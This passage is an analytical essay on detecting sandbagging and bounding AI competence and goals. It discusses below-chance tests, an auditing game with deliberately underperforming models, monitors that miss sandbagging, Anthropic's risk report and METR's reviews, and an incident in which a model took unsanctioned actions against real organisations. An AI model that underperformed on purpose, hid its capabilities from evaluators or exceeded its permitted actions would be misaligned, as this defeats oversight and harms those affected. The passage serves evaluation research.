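The calculation also assumes that the model guesses at random whenever it can't identify the right answer. A model with a common misconception could score below 25% without deliberately underperforming, as people do on trick questions. To fail a question deliberately, a model only needs to recognise one wrong option. A score of 10% therefore shows that the model has some information about most of the questions, but it may not have enough to answer them correctly.

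### What small models did when told to underperform

Cacioli tried the method on three small language models in April 2026 (*Below-Chance Blindness*). Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform deliberately. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. Cacioli also used a third prompt, on about a third as many questions, to instruct the models to pick the option least likely to be correct. The table shows average scores over the four subjects.

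| Model | Normal prompt | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 5% |

None of the models scored below chance in any subject when told to underperform. The lowest score was Llama's 15.6% in law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, so their results provide little evidence about the method. Llama followed the instruction, but it tended to choose options in the middle of the list, mainly E and F, rather than avoid correct answers. In physics, its score on questions whose correct answer was E rose by 33 points.

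An evaluator who saw only Llama's score of 26% would have inferred that it could answer at least 18% of the questions without guessing. Its normal score puts that minimum at 33%. Both lower bounds are correct, but the first is much less useful, and the evaluator could not have known this from the lower score alone.

The experiment was also a hard test of the method. With 500 questions, the method could reliably detect only scores of about 6% or less. If Llama's normal score in law reflected full effort, it knew about 18% of the answers. Getting all of those wrong and guessing on the rest would have given it 8%, which is too close to the 10% expected by chance to detect reliably. The same applies to physics and law for all three models. This limit doesn't account for the result, since the actual scores were all well above 10%, but it shows that below-chance tests work best on subjects the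 model knows well.

Qwen's economics scores illustrate the problem with partial knowledge. When told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen picked the correct one only 2.4% of the time, which would imply that it knew at least 76% of the answers. Its normal score of 54.6% implies that it knew about 50%, if it was trying fully. It seems much more likely that the gap arises because an implausible option is easier to spot than the right one, though Qwen might have been holding back under the normal prompt.

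*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether Llama was choosing answers by position by rotating the options so that the content at every position changed. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. After the rotation, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. However, it kept the same letter on only 37% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming the explanation. The preference for certain positions is clear over the whole test but doesn't determine each answer.

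The 4% figure shows how a false alarm could arise. If every correct answer had been at A, Llama would have scored far below chance and seemed to be avoiding answers it knew. An evaluator can prevent this by spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions.

Cacioli proposes that a sudden preference for a few positions could itself be a sign of sandbagging, but warns that only one model showed the pattern clearly, that other stressful prompts might cause it too, and that a more sophisticated model may underperform in some other way. Even people who fake rarely score below chance. A score below chance on a well-designed test is therefore strong evidence of deliberate failure, but scoring above chance does little to show honest effort.

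### An auditing game

The models in these experiments weren't trying to avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, made the problem harder in an auditing game published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones.

Scores and answers alone did not separate the underperforming models from the honest ones, and prompts that asked for full effort were unreliable. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better, but other unusual behaviour could cause errors. A little further training on correct answers worked best. It restored full performance in the underperforming models every time, even with a single worked example. But it sometimes also raised the scores of honest models, so a rise did not prove that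 a model had been holding back.

Those false alarms matter less for bounding a model's competence than for inferring its goals. If a few examples raise a model's score from 30% to 60%, users could presumably do the same, so the evaluator should treat 60% as the lower bound whether the model was sandbagging or just needed help.

Cacioli describes another test, in which Tice and colleagues (2024) added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, so if its score rises, the noise has probably disrupted something that was lowering the score. Like the training method, this test requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

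Reading a model's written reasoning requires less access, but it isn't reliable either. Cacioli also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which, 16% to 36% of the time, advanced models sandbagged without being detected by a monitor that read their reasoning.

### Tasks that people can check and train on

The success of further training in the auditing game supports an assumption that would give an upper bound on a model's competence. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith hypothesized that models can't sandbag on *checkable* tasks. That is, if a model that isn't vastly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether the task has been done, then with rare exceptions existing training methods can get the model to do it.

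Training changes a model's weights in whatever direction makes success more likely, so a model that holds back will keep getting corrected until it stops holding back. If it still fails after thorough training, it probably lacks the ability. Suppose an evaluator trains the model to a score of 0.5 and assumes that, after such training, the score is at most 0.1 below the model's competence, k. The evaluator can then conclude that k is between 0.5 and 0.6. The 0.1 is still an assumption about effort, but it is more credible than assuming that an untrained model tried its best.

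This covers only the tasks that people can check. Suppose they can check 60% of the tasks in some area of work, and the trained model solves half of those. As with the crashed runs, its success rate on the other 40% could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall competence could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, even if the assumption holds perfectly for checkable tasks.

Some of the most important tasks are in that 40%. It may take years to find out whether a piece of safety research was any good, and reviewers may not agree even then. Checking other tasks would be too dangerous. Evaluators can't let a model take over a company's real servers to see whether it can, so they use simulations and have to assume that the model performs as well there as it would in reality.

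Training also requires correct solutions to learn from. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will supply about ten successes to reinforce. If it never succeeds, someone has to show it a correct solution. Nobody can do that for tasks beyond human ability, so the assumption is weakest for the abilities that would be most worrying.

Finally, getting a model to perform well in training doesn't guarantee that it will try elsewhere. A model could do its best on coding problems with automatic tests and put less effort into an open-ended research question. The hypothesis helps to bound k but does little to bound e outside training.

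### Anthropic's risk report as a joint bound

Developers have begun to publish documents that combine evidence about goals with evidence about competence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, called Model 2. One part is about whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe from inside an organisation, for example by corrupting safety research or copying themselves to outside computers.

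thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's full definition of misalignment, which concerns the model's internal computations. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Honest mistakes don't count, so the definition separates the model's objective from its competence.

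Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without anyone noticing. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that misalignment limited to particular situations has low expected harm. Finally, it argues that monitoring would probably stop most kinds of harm in time.

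In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

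We can read METR's argument as a bound on pairs of objective and competence. A model may or may not have harmful goals, and it may or may not be able to carry out a catastrophic plan without getting caught. Only the combination of harmful goals and high competence leads to the catastrophe. An evaluator who rules out that combination can conclude that the risk is low without knowing which of the other three is true. METR rules it out by arguing that the model lacks the competence, and leaves the model's goals largely open.

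The probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either one, so an upper limit on the probability of high competence also limits the risk, whatever the goals are. The figures in the table are invented.

| Chance of high competence | Chance of harmful goals | Chance of both, at most | Chance of both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
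| 90% | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| 90% | 2% | 2% | 1.8% |

In the first row, the evaluator can be quite unsure about the goals and still conclude that the risk is at most 2%. In the third row, the evidence about competence no longer helps, and only better evidence about goals can lower the bound on the risk, as in the fourth row. The last column multiplies the two chances, which is valid only if competence and goals are independent. An evaluator who can't defend that assumption should use the third column.

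The corner doesn't include every kind of harm. Anthropic lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research as one of its eight pathways, and a model doesn't need exceptional skill to put in less than full effort. Anthropic argues that this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people would probably catch it. Thezvi finds this plausible for conscious sandbagging but less so for underperformance from lack of motivation, some of which he thinks clearly exists. Safety research is hard to check, so we can't rely on training to remove this underperformance.

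Thezvi also objects that the threat model focuses on intended harm. A model with no harmful goal might do as much damage by breaking something important during an ordinary task.

### How the argument depends on effort

Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities puts an upper limit on the models' competence, and any such limit depends on an assumption about how hard they tried. The evidence is that the models did badly at tasks such as hiding what they were doing and reasoning without writing their reasoning down. A model that could do these things might do badly on purpose to keep its developers from finding out.

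The evidence about goals depends in turn on the claim about competence. Anthropic treats not having observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which makes sense only if the models couldn't have hidden it. As thezvi points out, Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. It also lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

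So all of this evidence fits a model that has harmful goals, is good at hiding them, and consistently hides that skill. That isn't a reason to think this combination of goals and competence is likely, but ruling it out requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

Some of Anthropic's evidence is of this kind. Earlier models were too weak to hide much, and the company found no severe and pervasive misalignment in them. If it trained the newer models in similar ways, they probably resemble the earlier ones. This inference gets weaker with each change to the training process, and it can't rule out goals that appear only in more capable models. Carlsmith's hypothesis may help too, because an evaluator can check whether a model has completed a hidden side task in a simulation and can train a copy of the model to do it. If the trained copy still fails, the evaluator can put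 a limit on the model's competence without relying mainly on the model to try its best.

### Why growing competence weakens it

How much a model's limited competence reassures us depends on the plan it would need to carry out. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) said that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that would require the model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less about harm from a single action.

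An argument that a model is too unreliable to complete a long plan undetected can look very strong and then fail after a fairly small improvement in reliability. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and any mistake leads to its discovery. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. For a plan with one step, the first model already has a 90% chance. Real plans may allow the model to recover from mistakes, in which case the argument fails at a lower per-step success rate.

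The models have been improving on tasks that bear on this. On Anthropic's test of how well models can substitute for its own researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Thezvi. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development.

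Upper bounds on competence are also getting harder to establish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. An upper bound requires tasks that the model tries to do and fails. Once a model passes every task in a test, its score is only a lower bound, even if the evaluator is certain that it made full effort.

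Growing competence also makes the evidence about goals less informative. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals, and that an alignment assessment never flags a harmless model. If the assessment catches 90% of harmful models, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%. If models get better at recognising tests and the assessment catches only 50% of harmful ones, the same clean result lowers the chance only to 5.3%. If it catches 10%, the same result lowers the chance only to 9.1%.

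METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested to METR that it might have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Such evidence isn't available for a model like Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use.

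### What evidence about goals would have to show

If competence tests can no longer rule out that a model is both highly capable and has harmful goals, the evaluator needs to know how often an alignment assessment would catch a model with such goals. The evaluator can measure this directly by training some models to have harmful goals and testing whether assessors can identify them without being told which they are. To show with 95% confidence that an assessment catches at least 90% of such models, the assessors would have to find 29 out of 29. The auditing game had only five models, and the assessors didn't reliably identify the underperforming ones.

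Even a perfect record of detecting planted goals would apply only to models like the ones tested. Goals that developers plant deliberately may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, just as a judge model may be more accurate on labelled transcripts than on new ones. Anthropic has experimented with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and uses the results as part of its case. The evaluator has to defend any assumption about how far those results carry over to ordinary training.

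Long periods of safe use are also evidence, but mainly about common situations. They can't rule out a goal that affects behaviour only in conditions that are rare in testing, and a harmful model might wait for an opportunity that hasn't arisen yet.

Observed misbehaviour can be more informative, because it puts a lower bound on how often a model acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The rate for this set-up was therefore 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

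These actions showed considerable competence, but they fit several objectives. The model may have wanted to complete the task and not cared about the harm, or it may have misjudged where the simulation ended, which would be a mistake and not misalignment under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. To test whether the model misjudged the simulation's boundary, an evaluator could repeat the exercise in a sealed copy of the environment and state clearly which systems are off limits. If the model still attacked those systems, a misunderstanding of the rules would be a much less likely explanation.

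SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this kind of risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the incidents. The incidents also give less reason to rely on monitoring, since Anthropic discovered the three earlier ones only in a retrospective review, which thezvi says was prompted by events at OpenAI. METR's reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the public version of the risk report left out.
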